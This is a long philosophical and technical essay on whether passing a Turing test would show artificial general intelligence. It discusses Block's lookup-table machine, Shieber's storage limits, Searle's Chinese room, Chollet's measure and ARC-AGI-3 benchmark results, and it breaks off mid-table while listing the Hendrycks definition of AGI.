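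In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that converses by looking up its replies. He assumed a test that lasts an hour. A typist can get through only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A team of programmers with a very large grant lists every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To give the machine a consistent personality, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say if her nephew sat her at a teletype and asked her silly questions. The machine itself does very little:

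1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge answers with C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
4. The two continue in this way until the hour is up.

The machine would do as well as Aunt Bertha whatever the judge asked, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the programmer who thought of the pun deserves the credit. He compared it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only copying each one's moves against the other.

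Someone might object that the intelligence of any computer belongs to its programmers. Block replied that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children do even though their parents worked hard to produce it. He also thought the table would be no more intelligent if it had come about by accident, without any programmers. The machine is unintelligent because it processes information in such an elementary way.

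The example is meant to refute the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything a judge might say. If that definition were correct, no possible machine could have this capacity and lack intelligence, so one conceivable exception is enough to refute it, even if nobody could ever build the machine. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he called "psychologism". He did not require an intelligent system to work as people do, and he thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because their psychology turned out to be quite different from ours.

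Block's machine would not be an AGI either, even if one rejects his intuition that it is no more intelligent than a toaster. An AGI has to cope with problems nobody prepared it for, but this machine can only give replies its programmers prepared, and it has none for a conversation that runs past an hour. The example therefore shows that passing does not *logically* guarantee AGI. But a forecaster wants to know whether a machine that people could build might pass without being general.

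### How long a table could last

Block expected readers to object that the table would be too big. He roughly estimated that an hour of conversation would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. He also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so the tapes storing the table could fit inside a head.

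Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that a system could in principle pass without intelligence, but argues that this makes no practical difference. He borrows from computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which one party tests another with randomly chosen challenges and accepts a small, calculable risk of being fooled. Suppose a system can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning, and judges try *k* of them, chosen independently and at random. The chance that it responds sensibly to more than three-quarters of those is less than e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred lines of questioning and about 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand. Good performance on a large sample is therefore very strong evidence that the system could also have responded sensibly to questions the judges didn't ask.

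Shieber's reasoning requires a large sample. The machine in the Kurzweil–Kapor wager gives only nine interviews over three trials, and with nine samples the formula guarantees only that the chance of a fluke is below 57 per cent. The reasoning applies to such a short test only if the judges change the subject often enough for each interview to count as many samples.

A system that relies on stored replies needs an entry for each thing the judge might say, including everything she doesn't say. The following calculation applies Shieber's method to a two-hour typed test. It makes four assumptions:

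- The judge types three characters a second, or about 36 words a minute, for the whole two hours. That makes 21,600 characters.
- Each character carries about one bit of information, the estimate for English that Shieber uses. The figure is low because most strings of letters are not English. On this estimate there are about 2ⁿ different texts of *n* characters.
- The table needs at least one bit of storage for each conversation, which is generous to the table.
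- No table can hold more than about 10¹²⁰ bits, or roughly 2⁴⁰⁰. Shieber takes this limit on the information in the accessible universe from work in quantum gravity.

Two hours of questions then allow about 2²¹⁶⁰⁰ different conversations, a number with about 6,500 digits. A table that used the whole universe for storage could cover questions totalling about 400 characters. The judge would type that many in a little over two minutes, or about four and a half if she spent half her time reading replies. Better storage technology would hardly help, because doubling the storage adds only one character, or a third of a second of typing.

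Shieber's own estimates, which assume speech at 200 words a minute, are shorter. The calculations accompanying *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) give a limit of 36.6 seconds for a store the size of the universe with one bit in every smallest physically meaningful volume. Signals would take billions of years to cross such a store, and allowing for communication time lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds.

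The same arithmetic shows that language models are not tables of this kind. A two-terabyte model file contains about 2⁴⁴ bits. A table of whole conversations that size could cover only the first 44 characters, or about fifteen seconds of typing. A model that stays coherent for an hour must be doing something else, although it may still reuse many memorised phrases and arguments.

Block's fallback argument was that real people in a long test get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them might combine a smaller table with conversational tricks. He was thinking of tricks like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about their father. Such a hybrid might do well against casual judges, but it would do badly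 in an adversarial test, where the human confederates have every reason not to ramble.

### Why a compact imitator is harder to rule out

Block's machine could in principle still pass a test that included pictures and sound. Block asked readers to imagine Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of black-and-white dot pictures. Such Martians could be intelligent, yet they could receive only a finite number of different picture sequences in an hour. Programmers could in principle list all of these sequences and store a response to each. Block thought the same method would work for the other senses, so that a robot with a big enough table of responses could behave in every situation as intelligently as a person.

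In practice, the table would become too large to store even sooner with pictures than with words. Suppose a photograph takes up 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits, and only one bit in a thousand affects what a sensible person would say about it. The judge could then send any of 2⁸⁰⁰ relevantly different photographs, and that number is the square of the number of bits the universe could hold. The table would therefore be too large to store even if it only had to cover replies to a single photograph with no text.

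A program that works out its replies is much harder to defeat in these ways. Its record of the conversation grows only in proportion to the conversation's length, and it does not need an entry for every photograph it might receive. A program that can keep going for ten minutes may therefore manage two hours on the same computer.

Block described compact imitators too. One calculates the movements of every particle in your body to predict what you would type. Others simulate your neurons or apply a complete theory of your psychology. He pointed out that if a simulation works for an hour, it might work for a decade with the same apparatus, since it only has to keep solving the same equations. He thought these machines were arguably unintelligent, because they manipulate descriptions of your thoughts without thinking them. He later told Shieber that this claim went too far.

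Whether or not these simulators have minds, they would be as general as the person they simulate. A machine that can work out what you would say about an unfamiliar problem can solve any unfamiliar problem that you can solve. A more limited imitator does threaten the claim that passing the test is sufficient for general intelligence. It would have enough knowledge and conversational skill to satisfy the judges, but would fail at tasks they did not try or could not fit into two hours. Longer tests and more media give the judges more chances to expose such an imitator, but no calculation about storage shows that it is impossible. Shieber says he has shown only that Block's argument fails, and he acknowledges that another argument against sufficiency might succeed.

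### The Chinese room and the robot

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a person could carry out a program without understanding what it was about. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English and no knowledge of Chinese. People outside pass him notes in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes, and passes them back. The Chinese speakers outside find his replies sensible, but he understands neither the notes nor the replies. Searle concluded that running the same program would not make a computer understand Chinese either.

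Searle wrote in his abstract that "no program by itself is sufficient for thinking". He accepted that machines can think, because he counted brains as machines, but he thought an artificial thinker would need causal powers equivalent to a brain's. Shieber's calculation doesn't affect this argument, since the rulebook might be short.

A test with images and sound may seem to answer the objection, because it gives the system's symbols some connection with the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the robot reply, which rests on this idea. It holds that if engineers put the computer inside a robot and it controlled something very much like perceiving and walking about, the robot would have genuine understanding, because its symbols would be causally connected to the things they refer to.

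Searle answered by imagining himself in the room inside the robot. *The Robot Reply* (Lee, 2002) quotes the passage, in which some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from a television camera and some of those he passes out work the motors in the robot's arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. He is still matching shapes, and he concludes that the robot has no intentional states, which are states that are about something, such as beliefs.

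If Searle is right, a test with pictures and sound is no better than a typed one at detecting understanding, because the man in the Chinese room would receive photographs and voice recordings as more symbols.

Searle's Chinese Room argument assumes that the room's answers are good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, its target is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by the material that plays the role. One can reject this theory of mind without doubting what the room can do. Searle's argument counts against a machine being an AGI only if the "intelligence" in "artificial general intelligence" requires understanding as well as ability. The same is true of Harnad's concession that a machine might behave as people do without having a mind.

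Block disagreed with Searle's general conclusion. He thought that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent and some are not, depending on whether their internal states affect one another the way ours do.

### Two objections from 2026

A Comment article in *Nature* claimed in early 2026 that language models already have human-level intelligence. Two of its critics repeated the older objection that such models only imitate intelligence.

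The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues that the Turing test by its nature cannot distinguish intelligence from a clever simulation. The test concerns what would lead us to judge that a machine is intelligent, but the question is what would make it intelligent. Similarly, a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal has not shown that he has found gold, because pyrite would also fit the definition. Feser takes intelligence to be the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another, and he regards skill at mathematics or language as a result of that ability.

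Feser then argues that we already know computers only simulate intelligence. Borrowing Searle's terms, he says that programs respond to the "syntax" of symbols (their physical properties) and never to their "semantics" (their meaning). The word "love" usually accompanies the concept of love, so a program that tracks the word can produce what a person who has the concept might write. More data makes the simulation more convincing but doesn't give the machine a grasp of the concept. Feser compares this to stage magic, where we know that Penn and Teller's tricks are not real magic, however good they become, because we know what kind of methods they use. He therefore refuses to treat intelligence and simulation as rival hypotheses to be weighed against the evidence.

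The comparison with stage magic does not work for intellectual abilities. A magician only pretends to saw a woman in half, but a program that prints a valid proof has produced a proof, even if we say it only "simulated" proving the theorem. One commenter on Feser's post says that computers able to do any human job would have massive consequences whether or not they were "really" intelligent. Another asks Feser to name a behaviour that requires real intelligence and that computers will therefore never show. He names none in the post. He says that programs are often "tripped up", but allows that more data might fix this. An objection that would hold however well a machine performed cannot show that the machine lacks an ability.

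Feser's argument is also incomplete as a claim about minds. Neurons respond to the physical and chemical properties of the signals that reach them. If responding only to physical properties rules out understanding meaning, people must understand by some further means, which is a much larger claim than the one about Penn and Teller.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing people and language models as two "black boxes" to be assessed by their outputs. He calls the symmetry fictitious. He argues that we get the concept of intelligence from people and have no other explanation than intelligence for their cognitive behaviour. Language models, in contrast, were designed by engineers, and we know that they work by statistically optimised prediction of tokens (words or parts of words), even if it is hard to retrace how a model reached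 a particular output. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains the output without supposing intelligence. He accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but he would want evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

Knowing how a machine does something is no reason to deny that it does it. A wiring diagram explains every answer a pocket calculator gives, and the calculator can still add. Under Vannacci's standard, a machine that its engineers completely understood could never be an AGI, no matter what it could do. The phrase "token prediction" also describes what the model's training rewards and the form its output takes, but explains little about what the model must work out to predict well.

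Still, Vannacci is right that we should not treat a person's answer and a model's answer as equally good evidence. If a stranger explains a joke, nobody suspects that she has read a thousand explanations of it. A language model may well have been trained on that many, and then its answer is weaker evidence that it could explain a new joke.

### A pass as inductive evidence

The philosopher James Moor proposed in 1976 that a Turing test is "a source of good inductive evidence" of intelligence (quoted in Shieber), without proving it. On this view, a machine's sensible answers in many conversations are evidence that it could also answer sensibly in others, and intelligence may be the best explanation of that ability. Later evidence could still overturn the conclusion that the machine is intelligent.

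Douglas Stalker replied to Moor in 1978 that the machine's following a computational procedure would explain a pass better than intelligence would. This is close to Vannacci's objection. Moor answered that intelligence was at least as good an explanation. Shieber doubts that this exchange would satisfy Block, because it is hard to say whether "the machine is intelligent" explains a pass better than "the machine is looking up replies in a table" without begging the question. But Shieber's own calculation helps Moor, because it shows on physical grounds that the table is practically impossible, without relying on any definition of intelligence.

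Bayes' rule shows how much depends on keeping false passes rare. Keep the 20 per cent starting confidence of the earlier example, but suppose that half of all general systems would pass. Let *f* be the false-pass rate, the probability that a system without general intelligence passes. Then:

P(general | pass) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × *f*)

If *f* is 5 per cent, this comes to 0.10 / 0.14, or about 71 per cent. If *f* is 0.5 per cent, it comes to 0.10 / 0.104, or about 96 per cent.

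| False-pass rate | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 38% | 14% |
| 5% | 71% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 96% | 11% |

Reducing the false-pass rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent makes a pass much stronger evidence of general intelligence, but a failure remains weak evidence against it, because half of the general systems fail too.

The thought experiments do not supply a value for the false-pass rate, *f*. Block's table adds practically nothing to it because nobody can build one. Searle's room and Feser's stage magic do not affect it if "general" refers to what a system can do. The rate depends on the imitators that people can build and on the rules of the test. Barnett's rule can give a machine a 37 per cent chance of passing even if each judge would probably unmask it. At that rate, a pass would raise confidence only from 20 to 25 per cent. Repeated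 attempts also weaken the evidence. If developers can try three times and report only a success, a false-pass rate of 5 per cent becomes 14 per cent, and confidence after a reported pass falls from 71 to 61 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent.

Poor controls can produce cruder false passes. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by relaying messages between the two judges, so that each is talking to a human. Organisers must therefore prevent the machine from contacting anyone outside the test. Shieber also warns about the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to subjects that the machine handles well. Readers of the transcript cannot tell that this has happened, so a published conversation is much weaker evidence for them than for an honest judge who chose the questions.

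A second test can partly make up for this. With a false-pass rate of 5 per cent, passing twice would raise confidence to 96 per cent if the two results were independent. But a machine that fooled one panel because it is good at conversation will probably fool the next for the same reason.

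## The objection that handling more modalities is not general intelligence

Critics object that a system without general intelligence might still pass the test, even if pictures and sound help a judge catch some imitators. A machine might handle text, images and sound as well as a person does and yet be unable to learn anything its makers did not teach it, and adding more modalities would not give it that ability.

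### Modality, domain, task and novelty

Suppose a judge has asked for the best move in a chess position. She can broaden her questioning in four ways:

- **Modality.** She sends a photograph of the board instead of typing out the position.
- **Subject domain.** She asks about contract law instead of chess.
- **Task.** She stays with chess but asks for a first lesson for a seven-year-old.
- **Novelty.** She makes up a rule that captured pieces change sides, and asks for the best move under it.

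The "general" in AGI refers mainly to handling a wide range of domains and tasks, including novel ones. Letting participants send images and audio files adds modalities to the Turing test, but the judge still chooses the domains, the tasks and how novel they are, and could already vary all three in a text-only test.

Handling more modalities does not necessarily bring a system closer to general intelligence, as two hypothetical systems show. The first handles only text, but after seeing a few typed examples of a new game, it works out the rules and soon plays as well as a person who saw the same examples. The second talks fluently, describes photographs and recognises voices. Its makers gave it thousands of abilities, but it never acquires another, so it can discuss the new game all afternoon without getting better at it. The first system is limited in that it cannot tell a judge what is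 in her photograph, but it is closer to an AGI because it can deal with problems its makers did not foresee.

Human cases also suggest that generality does not depend on any particular modality. A person blind from birth lacks a whole modality, but nobody thinks her intelligence is less general. The physicist Stephen Hawking continued to work on black holes after losing his speech and almost all movement to motor neurone disease. For years he wrote by selecting words on a screen with one small movement. However, a blind person can hear and touch, and Hawking could see and had grown up with a healthy body, so neither case shows that a mind could develop from text alone.

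Researchers have tried to separate modality from novelty. *DiG-bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can discover the rules of games, describes text versions of five games from ARC-AGI-3, a visual benchmark, made to gauge how much of the original games' difficulty came from visual and spatial reasoning. The text versions could not match the originals exactly, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial. So modality and novelty are distinct but not fully independent, since a judge who can use pictures can set some new problems that cannot be set in text alone.

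### The objection, premise by premise

1. An AGI can cope with problems that nobody prepared it for.
2. A system could handle text, images and sound as well as people do without being able to cope with such problems.
3. That system could pass a Turing test that uses text, images and sound.
4. Passing such a test therefore does not guarantee AGI.

The first premise comes from the common meaning of AGI. The second is plausible, and the fluent system with fixed skills illustrates it. These two premises don't establish anything about the test, though people who say that "multimodal is not general" often stop there. The objection also needs the third premise, which is much harder to defend because a hostile judge can ask the machine to learn something.

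*AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), an essay in The Gradient by Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, gives some support to the second premise. Spiegel accepts that skill with language is a reasonable guide to a person's general intelligence, but thinks it is a poor guide to a language model's, because the model's skill may come from entirely different mechanisms. One of his examples is a model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that they could work out the board position from the model's internal states, which suggested that it had learned how the game works. A later analysis found that it also relied on rules of thumb that don't hold in every game, such as treating square B4 as empty if B4 had not been played before A4.

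Rules of thumb like this tend to fail in unusual positions, and a hostile judge will look for them. Spiegel's example therefore supports the second premise more than the third. He also says that existing models "pass Turing tests", but does not distinguish five minutes of chat from two hours with an expert.

### Specialists joined together

Developers could build a fluent system with fixed skills by connecting existing programs. A speech recogniser turns the judge's recording into text, a captioning program describes her photograph, a language model writes an answer, and a synthesiser reads it aloud. If she asks for a chess move, a chess program supplies one. The worry is that such a system could pass the test even though no part of it has general intelligence.

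A good judge would look for failures where the system's separate programs pass information to each other. For example, she might send a photograph of her kitchen and ask, three messages later, whether the sieve would fit inside the blue pan. If the captioning program wrote only "a kitchen with pans on the wall" before she asked, the language model lacks the information to answer. Engineers can fix this fault by letting the language model query the captioning program again, but the judge can then look for a similar fault elsewhere in the system.

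Spiegel thinks that even a single multimodal model is made of separate parts. Engineers often train a module for each modality and then map the outputs into a shared space of numbers. Other modules, one per modality, turn those numbers back into words or pictures. He argues that these output modules then hold much of a concept's meaning, which may differ between them. This is a reason to doubt one method of building an AGI. It does not show that a system with inconsistent concepts would fool a judge, because the judge could ask about the same thing in words and in pictures and compare the answers.

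The Metaculus forecasting criteria try to exclude bundles by requiring a single "unified" system. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an older copy of its question on weaker systems, explains that the system should not be "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one of the listed tasks. To check this, the criteria require the system to be able to describe what it is doing, for instance while it plays a video game, though this is not meant as a test of introspection.

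This excludes a crude bundle in which the part that talks has no access to the part that plays. But a language model that reads the game program's log could report the program's progress. A developer could also train one neural network on all four of the Metaculus conditions. That network would be unified in every ordinary sense but might still learn nothing else. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises a similar worry about Metaculus's harder question, that a rigid model unable to create new capabilities for itself might count. Traders in that very small play-money market gave a 76 per cent chance that its creator would judge the criteria too weak.

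A system made by joining specialists together can still be general. Human brains have specialised parts too, as shown by people who lose language but can still do mathematics. Such a system is general if one of its parts can learn unfamiliar tasks and pass on what it learns. Without such a part, merging the specialists into one network would not make the system general. A criterion meant to exclude fixed skills would do better to test learning directly.

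### Chollet's measure

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a measure of learning in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that performance at any one task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can buy it with training data or with knowledge they build in. What should count is skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. In simplified form:

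Intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

- **Value** is the weight given to a task. To measure human-like intelligence, one gives high weights to tasks that matter to people and no weight to the rest.
- **Skill** is the level of performance the system has to reach on the task.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of a good solution that the system cannot get from its starting state and the simplest program that does perfectly on the practice examples. It runs from 0 to 1, and it is 0 if that program already works in the final test.
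- **Priors** are the share of a good solution that the system has before it starts to practise.
- **Experience** is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during practice, relative to the size of the solution. Information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again when it comes round again.

The full formula also averages over the courses of training a system might go through, counting only those that bring it to the required skill.

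In an invented example, two systems reach the same skill at a new game. For both, the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 and the priors are 0.2. The first system needs experience of 0.3, so its score for the game, leaving out value and skill, is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second learns less from each round and needs experience of 0.8, so it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. A third system has the winning strategy built in. Its generalisation difficulty is close to 0, so its score is also close to 0, even if it plays better than the other two.

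The formula does not include modality. The fluent system with fixed skills would score about zero no matter how many kinds of file it accepted, and the text-only learner could score well on any task that text can convey.

The measure also has drawbacks. Chollet defines its terms by the length of the shortest computer program that does a job, and no general method can compute that length, so anyone who wants a number has to use a substitute. He also says that he is not offering the "one true" definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, grants that learning efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. This doubt has some merit, because a system that learns quickly but has so far learned nothing could score very well without yet being able to do any useful work.

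### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a player

Chollet's substitute is a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI. In the first, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A harder version followed in 2025. ARC Prize, the non-profit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, came to suspect that AI systems had seen too many puzzles of this kind. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark.

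ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and the game waits for each action. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", so that players need little beyond a basic grasp of objects, shapes and simple physics.

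The scoring compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline, and squares the ratio:

Level score = (human actions / system actions)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and extra credit for beating the baseline has a cap. A system could therefore solve all the games with about 30 per cent more actions than the baseline and total 60 per cent, so the total is not the share of games solved.

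ARC Prize (2026) announced at the launch that humans score 100 per cent. According to the paper, ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. So some untrained people can solve each game, but a typical person would not solve them all. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck.

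### From under 1 per cent to 99.9 per cent

The best models of March 2026 could all hold a conversation, and several could interpret photographs, but they made almost no progress in these games. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored close to perfect on one of two setups, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| System | Conditions | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
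| Grok 4.20, at launch | Common prompt, no tools | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4, at launch | Common prompt, no tools | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at launch | Common prompt, no tools | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, at launch | Common prompt, no tools | 0.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning effort set to none | Provider Adapter harness | 96.7% |

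The launch scores come from the April revision of the paper; the launch announcement gave 0.26 per cent for frontier AI.

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it a task, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a very large gain.

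It is less obvious which harness is fairer for comparing models with people. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. But a person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, so a model that loses its reasoning after every move is at an odd disadvantage. OpenAI had made this complaint in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game where no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The question would hardly arise in a Turing test, because the developers would enter whatever combination of model and harness worked best.

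Some harnesses do supply the model with human insight. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one from Duke University, built around a few of the public games, that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another. The Provider Adapter's memory features, by contrast, are not specific to these games.

The low scores at launch seemed to confirm the second premise of the objection, because systems fluent in several modalities could not learn a game most people pick up in minutes. Later results weaken this evidence. The way the models kept their memory between moves may have caused part of the failure in March, and the Duke result shows that Opus 4.6 could play at least one of the games with help. The premise remains true as a matter of logic, but by September it was largely no longer true of the best systems on this kind of game.

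ARC Prize also reports that Astra, with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt, who leads ARC Prize, calling Astra the best model the organisation has tested. Yet ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and notes that it said at the launch that a saturated benchmark (one on which systems score close to the maximum) would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended.

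ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this definition, a system that cannot learn simple games clearly falls short, but learning them is only one of many requirements. ARC Prize's position is therefore consistent, although a sceptic may suspect that it will always find a reason to say no, especially since its paper calls the gap between AI and AGI "definitionally a moving target". Before Astra's release, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) made the related criticism that the benchmark ties intelligence so closely to one class of puzzle that it may end up measuring aptitude for that class.

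Counting actions also covers only part of Chollet's formula, because it measures experience during play but not priors. The designers try to control priors by keeping the private games unlike anything public. If a developer trained a model on many similar games, the model would start with more of the solution, and its action count would overstate how efficiently it learned. ARC Prize warns of this in its paper. Astra was not cost-efficient either. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

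### What a judge can teach in two hours

Defenders of the Turing test can answer the objection without a benchmark. The judge is allowed to teach the candidates something new during the conversation and see who learns it. If she does, the third premise fails, because she will notice that the fluent system with fixed skills does not learn.

Data on human players suggest that two hours is long enough to try this. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the median attempt at a game lasted 7.4 minutes, and people played about nine games in a 90-minute session. At that pace, a judge could fit about twelve games into two hours. Even shorter trials may be informative, since AI GameStore, another benchmark mentioned in *VISTA* (2026), gave each human player two minutes per game.

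Suppose the judge gives the same twelve new games to the machine and to a human confederate who has a 60 per cent chance of mastering each one. If the results are independent, the chance that the machine does at least as well as the person depends on how readily it learns:

| Machine's chance of mastering each game | Chance that it ties with or beats the person over twelve games |
|---|---|
| 0% | under 0.01% |
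| 20% | 3% |
| 40% | 21% |
| 60% (as good as the person) | 58% |

Twelve games are plenty to expose a machine that cannot learn at all, but too few to reliably detect one that learns somewhat worse than people. A machine with a 40 per cent chance of winning each game would tie or win overall about one time in five.

These figures overstate what the judge could do, for two reasons. She would have to run each game by hand, answering every move, so she would probably get through fewer than twelve. She would also find it hard to invent something new on the spot. The chess rule in the earlier example, under which captured pieces change sides, resembles an existing variant called crazyhouse, which a machine may have learned to play from its training data. Kamradt made a similar point about Pokémon in a talk that AI Engineer summarises, arguing that playing the game cannot cleanly separate learning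 from recall because material about it was already in the training data. ARC Prize needed a small game studio to produce its games. A judge could bring prepared games of that quality, but neither Barnett's conditions nor the Metaculus criteria require her to.

A single session leaves no time for slow learning, such as learning a new job, and cannot show whether the machine will retain what it learns. Many AI systems can use what a judge teaches them while it remains in the conversation, but they start the next conversation without it. To detect this, the judge would have to come back a week later and ask for another game by the same rules. Barnett's conditions and the Metaculus criteria don't require a second visit.

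So the third premise holds only for judges who ask questions without trying to teach the machine anything. Organisers could meet most of the objection by requiring each judge to spend part of the session on prepared, unfamiliar tasks. Given Astra's results, though, they should not expect simple games to expose the best machines.

### Whether an AGI needs a body

Movement is a modality too, but people who want an AGI to have a body usually want more than a test with movement added. Spiegel argues that a complete definition of AGI has to cover physical problems such as repairing a car, untying a knot and preparing food. Unlike a game of Othello, sweeping a floor can't be done with pen and paper, and Spiegel concludes that a system needs to interact with an environment to develop the kind of understanding physical tasks require.

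Hawking poses a problem for the first claim, because he could not have untied a knot. Spiegel could reply that Hawking lacked the muscle control to do it, not the intelligence. The Metaculus condition about the model car draws the same distinction, since it allows the system to be "equipped with appropriate actuators", the motors and grippers that carry out its commands. On this view, a system only has to be capable of using a body if given one. A reasonable version of the requirement would be that the system can learn to use a robot it has never controlled about as quickly as a person learns to operate an unfamiliar machine. Robotic skill would then be one more case of skill acquisition, alongside games and languages.

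A conversation with pictures can test some of this. The judge can photograph a half-built model car and ask which part comes next, or which part is on backwards. But she cannot find out whether the machine would press a plastic tab hard enough to click into place without snapping it, because that depends on continuous feedback from touch.

The evidence on Spiegel's second claim is mixed. ARC Prize describes a maze game in which Astra, which could run code, wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the moving guards and checked its predictions against what happened. Astra had no body, but it learned by acting on an environment. This fits badly with Spiegel's conjecture that language models work by memorising abstract rules about symbols. However, a game on a coloured grid is also symbolic, like Othello, so success there is little evidence of an ability to deal with physical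 things such as floors and knots.

Robots provide more direct evidence about physical skill. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. That is useful in a factory, where engineers can prepare a system for one job. The model-car condition requires a long assembly from instructions written for people, which is harder to prepare for, and success at sorting parts does not show whether the same robot could follow those instructions.

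## Criteria based on a profile of human abilities

A judge in a Turing test learns only about the abilities she thinks to test. Another way to recognise an AGI is to list the abilities people have, test the machine on each one, and compare the results with human performance. The machine doesn't have to convince anyone that it is human.

### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

The most detailed proposal of this kind, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025), defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for language models.

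The list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which grew out of a century of testing people. Psychologists gave large groups many tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds sets of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The theory arranges the results in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory or visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

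Hendrycks and colleagues score a system on ten broad abilities, each weighted at 10 per cent. A system that fully demonstrates all ten scores 100 per cent and counts as an AGI.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
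| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving problems that habit cannot solve | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
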